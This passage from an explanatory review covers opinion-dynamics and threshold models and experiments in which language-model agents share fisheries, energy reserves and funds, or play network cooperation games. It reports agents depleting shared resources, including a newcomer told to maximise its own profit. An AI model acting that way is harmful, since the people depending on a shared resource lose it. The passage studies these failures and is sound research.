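Bounded confidence has mixed support as well. Balietti and colleagues (2021) found that people's opinions converged more when they felt close to the other person. But in a 2015 experiment by Chacoma and Zanette, participants kept their opinion, compromised or copied someone else depending on differences in how confident they were, not on how far apart their opinions were.

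### Using the models to reduce polarisation

A social media platform might try to reduce polarisation by showing people more posts from the other side. Whether this helps depends on the rule people use to update their opinions. The table shows what happens when someone with opinion 0.2 and someone with opinion 0.8 read each other's posts, with *μ* = 0.25 where opinions change.

| Rule | Opinions afterwards |
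|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| Bounded confidence, *ε* = 0.35 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Repulsion above a distance of 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Depending on a model's assumptions, the same measure can reduce disagreement, have no effect or make it worse. Mäs, one of the modellers, told Waldrop that if a model's assumptions are false "even in small ways, the predictions can change dramatically". He urged great caution in using such models to change a platform's algorithms. In *Models of Social Influence*, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) likewise concluded that the field could not yet reliably predict particular real-life cases. They recommended using evidence from each setting to choose the assumptions for it, because a rule that fits online discussion may not fit conversation in person.

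Large field experiments have not settled which rule applies online. During the 2020 US election, researchers cut the share of posts from like-minded sources in Facebook users' feeds and found no reduction in polarised attitudes. Starnini and colleagues caution that Facebook was running special measures against misinformation at the time, so the result may not hold under normal conditions.

These models can also be tested against survey data. Gestefeld and colleagues (2022) found that opinions on the European Social Survey's 0-to-10 scale often form five peaks: one in the centre, one at each extreme, and one between the centre and each extreme. These patterns hardly change from year to year, although other surveys that follow the same people show that individuals often change their answers. A bounded-confidence model with a small enough *ε* can also produce five clusters, but without noise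 its agents never change their opinions once the clusters have settled.

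## How do local rules lead to sudden collapse?

Cooperation can fail within a few steps without any change in the rules, whereas opinion clusters can last a long time. In a threshold cascade, each person who acts gives the next one a reason to act. When a group overuses a renewable resource, each month's overuse leaves less of it to regrow, so the shortfall grows.

### One threshold in a hundred

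*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) takes Schelling's idea that people act once enough others have, and applies it to any choice between two actions. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot by breaking a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

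If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but no one else joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

This replacement raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds a more extreme case, a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1. All its members are eager to riot, but nobody will start, so there is no riot even though the average threshold is far below the 49.5 of the crowd in which everyone riots.

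Granovetter's riot model also describes a collapse of cooperation if "riots" is replaced with "stops paying into a shared fund". In the basic version, nobody who joins the riot later leaves it, so people who stop paying would not start again and the fund would not recover by itself.

For large populations, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less. If a share *r* is acting now, the share acting in the next step is *F*(*r*), and the process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, about 1.9% of people would riot alone, and the riot stalls at about four people. Raising the standard deviation to 12.5 increases the share who would riot alone to about 2.3%, and nearly everyone joins. The outcome changes abruptly at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

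People seldom see a whole crowd, so Granovetter also let friends count double. Suppose 48 of 100 people are rioting and someone has a threshold of 50%. If 15 of that person's 20 friends are rioting, the count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In simulations with friendships, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 most often ended with a single rioter, while the altered crowd rarely got beyond five or ten. The full riot was fragile because it depended on each person joining in turn. Chance gaps in a crowd's thresholds can also stop a riot. If a city has equal shares of people at each threshold from 0% to 99%, about 51% of randomly gathered crowds of 100 end with one rioter or none.

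Macy and Evtushenko object that this fragility depends on people following their thresholds exactly. In their version, a person with threshold *T* acts with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.2(*T* − *L*))) when *L*% of the group is acting. Someone with threshold 2 who sees a single rioter in a crowd of 100 then has a 45% chance of joining at each step. They drew 100 groups of 100 people from the bell curve at its critical spread. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the others failed. With these small errors, all of them reached everyone within about 25 steps. A stalled cascade can therefore be metastable, like the frozen cultures in Axelrod's model, because someone eventually acts by chance before their threshold is reached and the cascade resumes. In groups of ten, outcomes remained hard to predict because there were fewer people who might act early.

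### A stock that doubles every month

Five people fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they take their catch, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The table shows the stock at the start of each month.

| Month | 10 each | 11 each | 12 each | One takes 11, four take 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 98 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 40, emptied | 94 |
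| 4 | 100 | 30, emptied | – | 86 |
| 5 | 100 | – | – | 70 |
| 6 | 100 | – | – | 38, emptied |

If each person takes 10 tons a month, the catch is 50 tons and the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 11, the catch is 5 tons too high, and the stock is 10 tons short a month later. The shortfall then doubles every month and grows by another 10 tons, from 10 to 30 to 70. Even if only one person takes an extra ton each month, the lake is empty in month six.

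After a single month at 11 each, the stock is 90, and going back to the old catch of 10 each does not restore it. The stock falls to 80, 60 and then 20, and runs out in month five. Catching 9 each would hold it at 90, and catching 8 each would restore it to 100 in one month.

Whether self-interest leads people to empty the lake depends on what each person expects the others to do. If four people will go on taking 10 tons each a month, the fifth can take the other 60 tons at once or 10 tons a month indefinitely. Taking everything yields more only if the fishing would otherwise last less than six months. But if the fifth expects the lake to be emptied next month and the catch split equally among all five, taking a ton now is better than leaving it to grow to two tons and getting only 0.4 tons of that.

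Incentives cause a fishery to collapse if fishers gain by taking more even when they correctly foresee what will happen to the stock. Poor forecasting is the cause if a smaller catch would serve them better by their own standards, but they don't work out what their current catch will do to the stock. Telling these causes apart takes an experiment, because they look the same to an observer.

### Language models at the lake

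Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built such a lake for language-model agents and called it GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five copies of a model choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then discuss it. The stock doubles up to a maximum of 100, and it collapses permanently if it falls below 5. Two other scenarios replace the fish with pasture or clean river water, with the same arithmetic. A run counts as surviving if the resource lasts 12 months.

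Of the fifteen models in the study, GPT-4o did best, with survival in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo 40%, Qwen-110B 20% and GPT-4 6.7%. Each model had only 15 runs, so GPT-4o led Claude 3 Opus by a single run. Smaller models usually emptied the resource in the first month, which left each agent with about 20 units. Taking 10 units a month for 12 months would have given each agent 120, so greed alone is a poor explanation for the collapse.

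Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to agents not working out the long-term effect of their catches. Models that scored better on separate questions about the resource also preserved it for longer, but more capable models may be better at both. The researchers also added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much the group could take without shrinking the stock, and survival time rose by four months on average. This supports their explanation, though the sentence may also have given the agents a target to agree on.

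The survival rate fell to 33.3% when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, gives shared credit for an online service as an example of a resource that agents could exhaust in this way. It recommends enforcing limits on all users, because any who restrain their own use soon lose out to the rest.

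### Newer agents and shorter horizons

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but newer ones still exhaust shared resources in some settings. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with an ideal selfish player. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) drew electricity from a reserve that renewed itself. Each agent was told to keep its own supply going and could not talk to the others or see what they took. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, they could have cut their consumption, but they overdrew the reserve and reduced their own later supply.

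Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated that self-interested players who valued each round at 95% of the one before would have sustained the reserve, so selfishness did not make depletion inevitable. The agents' behaviour resembled that of players who cared much less about later rounds. But an agent that cared about the future and misjudged how fast the reserve renews could behave the same way.

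Predicting what other agents will do can hasten collapse, since an agent that expects the others to empty the lake has a reason to take the fish first. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without discussion, using five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and several reasoning templates. With a template limited to the current situation, the resource lasted for 26.5% of the 12 rounds on average. A template for inferring the others' intentions lowered this to 16.4%. Two other templates that relied on prediction raised it to 32.2% and 46.5%, so prediction is not harmful in general.

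Yuan and colleagues' own template reached 85.2%. In it, each agent works out from the shared situation how to divide the resource, then takes its share. Without the step in which agents check whether they are all drawing on the same resource, the figure fell to 58.1%, because the agents divided up the whole stock instead of only the part that would grow back.

Agents can also misjudge a stock because they have the wrong information. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents competed in a game where green energy supposedly restored a shared biosphere but in fact only slowed its loss. The agents depleted the biosphere less when they could see its current level.

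### When the lake cannot feed everyone

In a harsher version of GovSim, the forecast matters less than who makes the sacrifice. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) required each of five agents to cover seven units a round from its catch and savings or leave the game permanently. The study tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. With a lake that could yield 50 units a round, all five agents survived 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs. When agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them, all five survived in 75% of runs, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. These figures are also not comparable with those from 2024, because agents in the original GovSim cannot starve.

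Rehm then shrank the lake until it yielded 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not for five. No group avoided starvation without laws, and 2.5% of groups avoided it with them. The agents could have removed a member in time, and they often drafted laws to do so. But across all the lakes, laws whose preview named the agent that would be removed passed only 1.6% of the time.

To find out why, Rehm put one such law to many separate votes. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen in a later round. Self-interest explains only part of this reluctance, since removing one agent would leave more for the other four. A starting reserve of 100 units raised the share of groups in which no agent starved to 27.5%, and most of those groups still had all five members.

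### Contributions that ignore the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which six players try to build up a shared fund. Each player starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into the fund and then sees what the others gave. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose what they have left with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

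If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − *p*) units. If everyone gives an equal share of the 120-unit target, each keeps 20. These amounts are equal at *p* = ½, so a group that adapts to the risk should give nothing below that probability and just enough to reach the target above it. A player should give nothing when *p* is 0, or once the pool has reached the target or can no longer reach it. Even at high risk, individual incentives can lead a group to miss the target, because one player's 40 units are not enough if nobody else contributes.

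Huynh and colleagues tested five models of the kind companies might deploy in large numbers, with six copies of one model in each group. If the models had adapted fully, the average contribution would have been 0 in the second column of the table and 10 in the third.

| Model | Average contribution at *p* = 0 | Average over *p* = 0.1 and 0.9 | Games that reached 120, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
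| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% |

All the models except Grok 4.20 gave almost the same amount at every risk above zero. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at *p* = 0.9 and none did at *p* = 0.1. A player who badly wants to avoid losing everything might reasonably give 20 even at low risk, but that can't explain giving when there is no risk.

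The instructions may explain some of this behaviour, because they said that the group "must" reach the target and never stated a player's own goal. Neutral wording changed little, but when Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk, and Qwen gave 4.8. Even with this addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly responded to the size of the risk, giving 7.7 at *p* = 0.1 and 20.1 at *p* = 0.9.

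Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave about the same at low and high risk, even though in separate questions they mostly identified whether paying or keeping was better at a given risk. This suggests that failure can come not only from incentives and poor forecasting but also from agents that can work out the better choice and don't act on it. Poor arithmetic may still play a part in other cases. With five scripted partners who never paid, Qwen and Grok each put in more than 11 units after the target had become unreachable, but the game did not display the running total.

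The clearest collapse came in Qwen's last round. Its players usually gave 2 units per round for nine rounds and then nothing, which leaves the pool at 108. At *p* = 0.9, each player then has a 10% chance of keeping their remaining 22 units, so they can expect 2.2 units on average, compared with 4 if they had never contributed.

One such player can also ruin a group that would otherwise succeed. Six copies of Gemini reached the target every time, but five copies with one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. As in Granovetter's square, replacing one member changes the outcome for everyone. Here, though, the group fails because equal shares leave no margin for a missing contribution, not because players imitate each other. Groups of Claude or Grok could absorb the loss because they contribute more than they need to.

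Copying successful players sustained cooperation on Nowak and May's grid, but it can make these failures more common. Members of a group share the same risk, so whoever gives less can expect to keep more. Huynh and colleagues calculated which model would spread if agents tended to copy higher earners. Qwen does best in a population of six, which forms a single group. At *p* = 0.9, groups would then reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. Gemini does best at *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9 in a population of 30 that meets in random groups of six, because agents there also compete with members of groups that kept their savings.

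## Do people and language models on a network cooperate as the models predict?

The grid models assume that players compare payoffs and copy whoever earned the most. In the largest experiment of this kind with people, the shape of the network made little difference to cooperation. Other experiments suggest this is because people respond more to what their neighbours did than to what those neighbours earned. Language models playing the same game have cooperated at close to the average human rate, but with different decision rules.

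### Two networks and 1,229 people

In the experiment, published in 2012, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues placed 625 people on a 25-by-25 lattice with joined edges, so that everyone had four neighbours. Another 604 people played on an uneven network, where each had 2 to 16 neighbours. In every round, each person chose either to cooperate or to defect with all their neighbours. Two cooperators got 7 each, a defector facing a cooperator got 10, and everyone else got 0. These are Nowak and May's payoffs with *b* = 10/7, or about 1.43.

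Theory had predicted more cooperation on the uneven network. In 2005 Santos and Pacheco used simulations to argue that well-connected players, or hubs, stabilise cooperation. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) summarises this finding by calling hubs amplifiers. Suppose a hub cooperates, as do 8 of its 16 neighbours. It earns 7 from each of those 8, or 56 in total. A defector whose only contacts are this hub and another defector earns 10, so it copies the hub. A defecting hub would earn 80 at first, but its earnings would fall towards 0 as its neighbours copied it.

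People did not cooperate as the models predicted. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalyses the data, reports that cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks over 52 rounds. Over the whole game, people cooperated 36.8% of the time on the lattice and 40.5% on the uneven network.

The 35% share of cooperators on the lattice is compatible with the automaton, in which players copy their best neighbour. In Schweitzer and colleagues' classification, players with four neighbours and a *b* between 1.33 and 1.5 end up with a shifting minority of cooperators. Testing whether people copy their best neighbour requires data on their individual choices.

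The test on the uneven network may also have left out the advantage that makes hubs influential. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models and includes the instructions given to them. According to these instructions, a player sees each neighbour's earnings rescaled to the player's own number of neighbours. The hub has 16 contacts and earns 56, so the defector with two contacts would see 56/16 × 2 = 7, less than the defector's own 10. If people saw the same display, even someone trying to copy the highest figure would have had no reason to copy the hub.

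Both groups also played a version in which the connections changed after every round. Cooperation was then 29.2% on the lattice and 32.2% on the uneven network, about 8 percentage points lower than with fixed neighbours. This looks like a modest benefit from stable relationships, but the instructions describe a game in several parts, so people may also have cooperated less because of what happened in an earlier part.

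### What people respond to

A separate experiment by Arne Traulsen's group avoided this problem by using different people for the two conditions. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed its data. Groups of 16 people played 25 rounds on a 4-by-4 lattice with joined edges, without knowing how many rounds they would play. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in 10 groups everyone moved to a random position after each round. The two conditions didn't differ significantly in the level of cooperation, its decline over time or the way people changed their moves.

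The players showed only a slight tendency to copy their most successful neighbour, as players do in Nowak and May's model. About 75% of moves matched that neighbour's previous move, but the neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason counted as an imitator. To estimate how many matches would occur by chance, Grujić and colleagues kept each person's moves and randomly reassigned their neighbours 10,000 times. Matches were only slightly more common in the real data than in the shuffled data, although the difference was statistically significant.

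A rule called moody conditional cooperation described the choices better. Jelena Grujić and colleagues had identified and named it in 2010, when 169 people played on a 13-by-13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Under this rule, people who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours cooperated, while people who have just defected are less likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours did. In the data from Traulsen's group, these tendencies cancelled out, so the number of cooperating neighbours seemed to have no effect until the analysis separated people by their own last move.

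A made-up example shows why such a rule makes the network unimportant. Let *x* be the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round. After cooperating, the player cooperates again with probability 0.40 + 0.30*x*. After defecting, the player cooperates with probability 0.35 − 0.15*x*. If cooperators are spread evenly, *x* is on average the same as the population's share of cooperators, *c*, and the share in the next round is

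*c*(0.40 + 0.30*c*) + (1 − *c*)(0.35 − 0.15*c*) = 0.35 − 0.10*c* + 0.45*c*²

Starting from 60%, cooperation falls to 45%, 40% and then 38% over three rounds, and stays there. The number of neighbours doesn't appear in the formula because each probability is a linear function of the share of cooperators. Payoffs don't appear either, so players are no more likely to join a cluster of cooperators even when it earns far more than the defectors around it.

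*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) tested this idea by modelling a population of steady cooperators, steady defectors and moody conditional cooperators, based on the observed behaviour. Cooperation was at the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

Traulsen's participants also changed their moves for no visible reason, even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had. This happened less often as the game went on but never stopped. Grujić and colleagues fitted three rules to the data, including copying the best neighbour with some random moves, and simulated each on much larger lattices. Fixed neighbours gave no advantage under any of the rules. When they removed the random moves from the copying rule, cooperation on a large lattice first dropped and then recovered as clusters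 formed, as the classical models predict. People therefore choose much too erratically for Nowak and May's mechanism to work, since it almost disappears when 5% of choices are random.

### When a fixed network does help

David Rand and colleagues showed in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014) that people on a fixed network can sustain cooperation if it is valuable enough. In their game, a cooperator paid a cost for each neighbour, and each neighbour received a benefit. Cooperation remained high when the ratio of benefit to cost was greater than the number of neighbours and declined when it was lower. The model in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place predicts this condition, *B*/*c* > *k*.

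The 2012 experiment doesn't clearly meet this condition. Its payoffs have no single ratio of benefit to cost, because both depend on what the other player does. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gets 7 instead of 10, a cost of 3, and gives the other player 7. That ratio is about 2.3, well below 4, the number of neighbours each player has on the lattice. Cooperating with a defector costs nothing and gives the other player 10. The results of the two experiments are therefore compatible.

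Rand and colleagues' result supports the condition for cooperation more than the mechanism behind it. The mathematical rule assumes that strategies spread because they earn more, but conditional cooperators could produce the same pattern if large benefits made them more willing to start cooperating and fixed neighbours gave them time to establish cooperation.

### Nine language models play the same game

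Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put a language-model agent at each position in the 2012 networks. The agents had the same payoffs and number of rounds as the people. The researchers labelled the two moves "GREEN" and "BROWN" instead of cooperation and defection to make the game harder to recognise. After each round, an agent saw its own and its neighbours' last moves and payoffs. Its stated goal was to maximise its own earnings.

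The first runs used nine open-weight models on the fixed lattice, including several versions of Llama, two DeepSeek models, Qwen3-32B and a SmolLM model. Levels of cooperation differed markedly, although the network and payoffs were identical. Qwen3-32B cooperated most. Two copies of Llama 3.1 with weakened safety training also behaved differently from the originals. Some of these differences could have been inflated because the program recorded "GREEN", the cooperative choice, when a model failed ten times to give a readable answer. A model that often broke the required format would therefore have looked cooperative.

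Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average was closest to the human average. The table shows the average rate of cooperation, followed by the standard deviation across individuals.

| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
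| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

The best of nine models will usually look more human than one picked in advance, so the similar averages in the first row are weak evidence. The other three rows are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose the model. Llama 4 matched people on one part of this test, since with fixed neighbours its cooperation was about the same on both networks, as theirs was. Its cooperation also fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. But on the uneven network, changing the neighbours in every round lowered people's cooperation by 8 points and raised Llama 4's by 5.

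Agents on the lattice were also far more alike than people. If every agent had cooperated at random with the same probability of 29.1%, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates over 52 rounds would have been about 0.063. The actual figure was 0.069. For people, chance would give 0.067, but the actual figure was 0.170. Some people cooperated much more than others throughout the game, whereas the agents hardly differed except by chance. Varying the randomness of the models' output (the "temperature") from agent to agent didn't widen the spread noticeably, and Qwen3-32B's agents were also more alike than people.

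Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared simulated agents with people by sorting each population's individual cooperation rates from lowest to highest and averaging the differences between the two lists. On the lattice, the closest simulation, in which a fifth of the agents chose at random, differed from people by 0.081. An imaginary population in which everyone cooperated at random with the same probability, equal to the human average, differed by 0.085. These results don't support their conclusion that such random variation can largely explain the differences between people on the lattice, because the best simulation reproduced those differences hardly any better than a population of identical players.

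A matching average proves little, as adding random players shows. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced some of the agents on the lattice with ones that cooperate at random half the time, the typical error in the average curve changed as follows.

| Share of coin-flippers | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error per round | 0.098 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.049 | 0.091 |

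The simulation came closest to the average human cooperation rate when most of its players chose by coin flip instead of using a language model. Llama 4 cooperated too little, and the random players raised the average. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used 20% random players in their main comparison, which better matched the fluctuations from round to round. They don't present this as a correction that makes the model behave like a human.

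People and agents differed most in their decision rules. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared the probability that a person or an agent would cooperate next, for each share of cooperating neighbours. On the fixed lattice, Llama 4's probabilities were typically 40 percentage points away from people's after a cooperative move. After a defection they were 24 points away, and Llama 4 responded to cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from people. With 20% coin-flippers, these gaps shrank to about 26 and 18 points. The curves hardly changed over 20 repeated runs, so an unlucky run can't explain the mismatch.

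A simulation like this might still forecast the average in a nearly identical experiment. It would predict poorly the effect of changing the rules, for example by hiding neighbours' moves, because that effect depends on how each player uses the information. Even the forecast may depend on how the instructions are worded. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that telling the agents their neighbours were human substantially affected their behaviour.

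### Does the shape of the network matter to language models?

In Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' data, Llama 4's averages on the two fixed networks differ by only 0.023, which suggests that the choice of network has little effect on it. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) found larger differences with smaller models. It placed 50 agents on networks where they had about four neighbours on average. Unlike the people in the 2012 experiment, an agent could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. It saw the history of its games with that neighbour and the share of all its neighbours who had cooperated in the last round. Each agent had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types.

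Qiu compared a regular network, where every agent has four neighbours, with two small-world networks and a scale-free network. A small-world network starts as a ring in which agents are connected to those nearby, and some links are then redirected at random. A scale-free network has a few hubs and many agents with two or three contacts. The table gives the share of pairs in which both agents cooperated over 20 rounds, so the figures aren't comparable with the individual rates above. The three Llama columns use different random seeds, which change the exact connections and which agents get which personalities.

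| Network | Llama, seed 42 | Llama, seed 100 | Llama, seed 2026 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.478 | 0.646 | 0.521 | 0.143 | 0.063 |
| Small-world, 10% redirected | 0.456 | 0.627 | 0.510 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Small-world, 50% redirected | 0.367 | 0.581 | 0.478 | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Scale-free | 0.420 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.182 | 0.063 |

In this experiment, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of network. With seed 42 on the regular network, Llama's result was 0.415 higher than Qwen's, while the largest difference between networks for any one model and seed was 0.111. Seeds also mattered more than networks, since changing the seed changed Llama's result on the same kind of network by 0.125 to 0.214. With only three seeds, small differences between networks are therefore hard to trust. The models were very small (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Gemma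 3 with 4 billion and a Qwen 2.5 model with about 1 billion), so larger models might differ less.

Qiu's main claim is that shortcuts across a network undermine cooperation by exposing protected clusters to distant defectors. Consistent with this, Llama agents cooperated most on the regular network under all three seeds, and also in larger populations of 100 and 300 agents. But Gemma agents cooperated most on the scale-free network, and with Qwen the scale-free and regular networks tied. At 300 agents, Llama's cooperation levels on the two small-world networks were almost identical, at 0.498 and 0.495.

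The explanation also conflicts with Qiu's description of the networks. In a tightly clustered network, an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, forming closed triangles. The share of closed triangles was 0.090 in the regular network, compared with 0.343 in the small-world network with 10% of links redirected and 0.138 in the one with 50%. The regular network was the least clustered of the four, so clustering can't be the reason it did best. It also differed from the others in giving every agent the same number of neighbours, which may matter more, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

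The personalities of the best-connected agents had a larger effect than the shape of the network. On the scale-free network, Qiu gave the five best-connected agents, or hubs, either the ESFJ personality, which the prompt describes as valuing "harmony and cooperation", or the ENTJ personality, which it describes as goal-oriented and strategic. Mutual cooperation was 67.5% with ESFJ hubs, 28.0% with ENTJ hubs and 43.8% when personalities were random. With another seed, ESFJ hubs raised it only from 49.2% to 54.8%. None of these scenarios places five ESFJ agents at poorly connected positions, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from their position and how much from having more agents whose instructions favour cooperation.

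When Qiu removed the sentence telling agents how many neighbours had cooperated, mutual cooperation fell from about 45% to about 25%. Removing the history of past moves in two-player games hardly changed the average. These agents therefore seem to have relied on their assigned personality and on how cooperative their neighbours were overall, and to have made little use of the retaliation that sustains cooperation between tit-for-tat players.

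### Tournaments between providers' models

Replacing the model behind a group of agents may change the group's behaviour more than changing how they are connected. In GovSim, too, whether the shared lake survived depended largely on the choice of model. Evolutionary tournaments compare models without a network, so they can show how much models differ but not how that difference compares with a network's effect.

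Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language and then converted them into code, instead of choosing move by move. The strategies played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

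A simulation then started with 12 agents, each assigned one of the three attitudes. For each match, an agent used a strategy picked at random from those with its attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaced another agent, until all 12 had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran each simulation 500 times.

Aggressive agents rarely won when each of the three attitudes started with four agents. With the most direct prompt, they took over in 2% of runs with Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If attitude had made no difference, they would have taken over in 33% of runs.

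Defectors win in a well-mixed population when players meet once, but here each strategy could respond to 1,000 rounds of past moves. Claude's aggressive strategies averaged 1.0 points per round against each other and 1.9 against cooperative ones. Its cooperative strategies averaged 1.9 against aggressive ones and 3.0 against each other, so they scored higher than the aggressive strategies against both types of opponent. Retaliation sustained cooperation here, as clusters of cooperators do on Nowak and May's grid.

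In this comparison, each provider's own model converted its strategies into code, so a difference in cooperation could really be a difference in programming. In a second tournament, reported in *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), GPT-5.4 Mini converted the strategies of four Chinese models. Aggressive agents took over in 1% of balanced runs with Qwen3-Max, 2% with Kimi K2.5, 8% with GLM-5.1 and 9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average of 5% was the same as for the four Western models, so the differences within each group were larger than the difference between the groups.

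The next table shows a harder test from both tournaments, in which eight of the 12 agents start aggressive. If attitude made no difference, the aggressive agents would take over in 67% of runs. The models wrote their strategies in response to a direct prompt, a story that disguised the game, or a request to criticise and improve their first attempt. In the last column, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

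| Aggressive takeovers | Direct | Disguised | Revised | Direct, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 48% | 44% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 36% | 43% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 57% | 38% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45% | 70% | 55% | 72% |

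Changing the prompt could matter as much as changing the model. The eight models ranged from 12% to 45% with the direct prompt, while Claude alone ranged from 12% to 59% depending on the prompt. Claude's revised aggressive strategies averaged 2.4 points against each other and 2.8 against cooperative strategies, much more than the originals, so the cooperative strategies lost most of their lead.

These figures don't support Zúñiga Bolívar's conclusion that the provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome. In the balanced test with the direct prompt, only Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out, and it differed from Google's other model about as much as from Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini. One of the largest contrasts he cites, 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash against 12% for Claude, compares a disguised prompt with a direct one. The figures are 65% and 32% when both models get the disguised prompt, and 24% and 12%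 when both get the direct one.

The rankings of the models also change easily between setups. With the direct prompt, Qwen3-Max was among the models most resistant to an aggressive takeover when there were no errors (19%), but it was the least resistant when there were errors (77%). Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Vallinder and Hughes, using older models and a game based on reputation, found Claude the most cooperative and GPT the least, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative in Zúñiga Bolívar's first tournament.

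Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt in the first tournament and in 6 of 12 in the second. These counts are less informative than they seem, because neutral strategies nearly always cooperated with cooperative ones and the two attitudes often finished almost level. When Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 convert about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies again, the winner changed in five of the 12 cases, and the number won by cooperative agents rose from 6 to 9. The share of aggressive takeovers moved by at most 4 percentage points, which is reassuring but not decisive, because nine tenths of the strategies in each set stayed the same.

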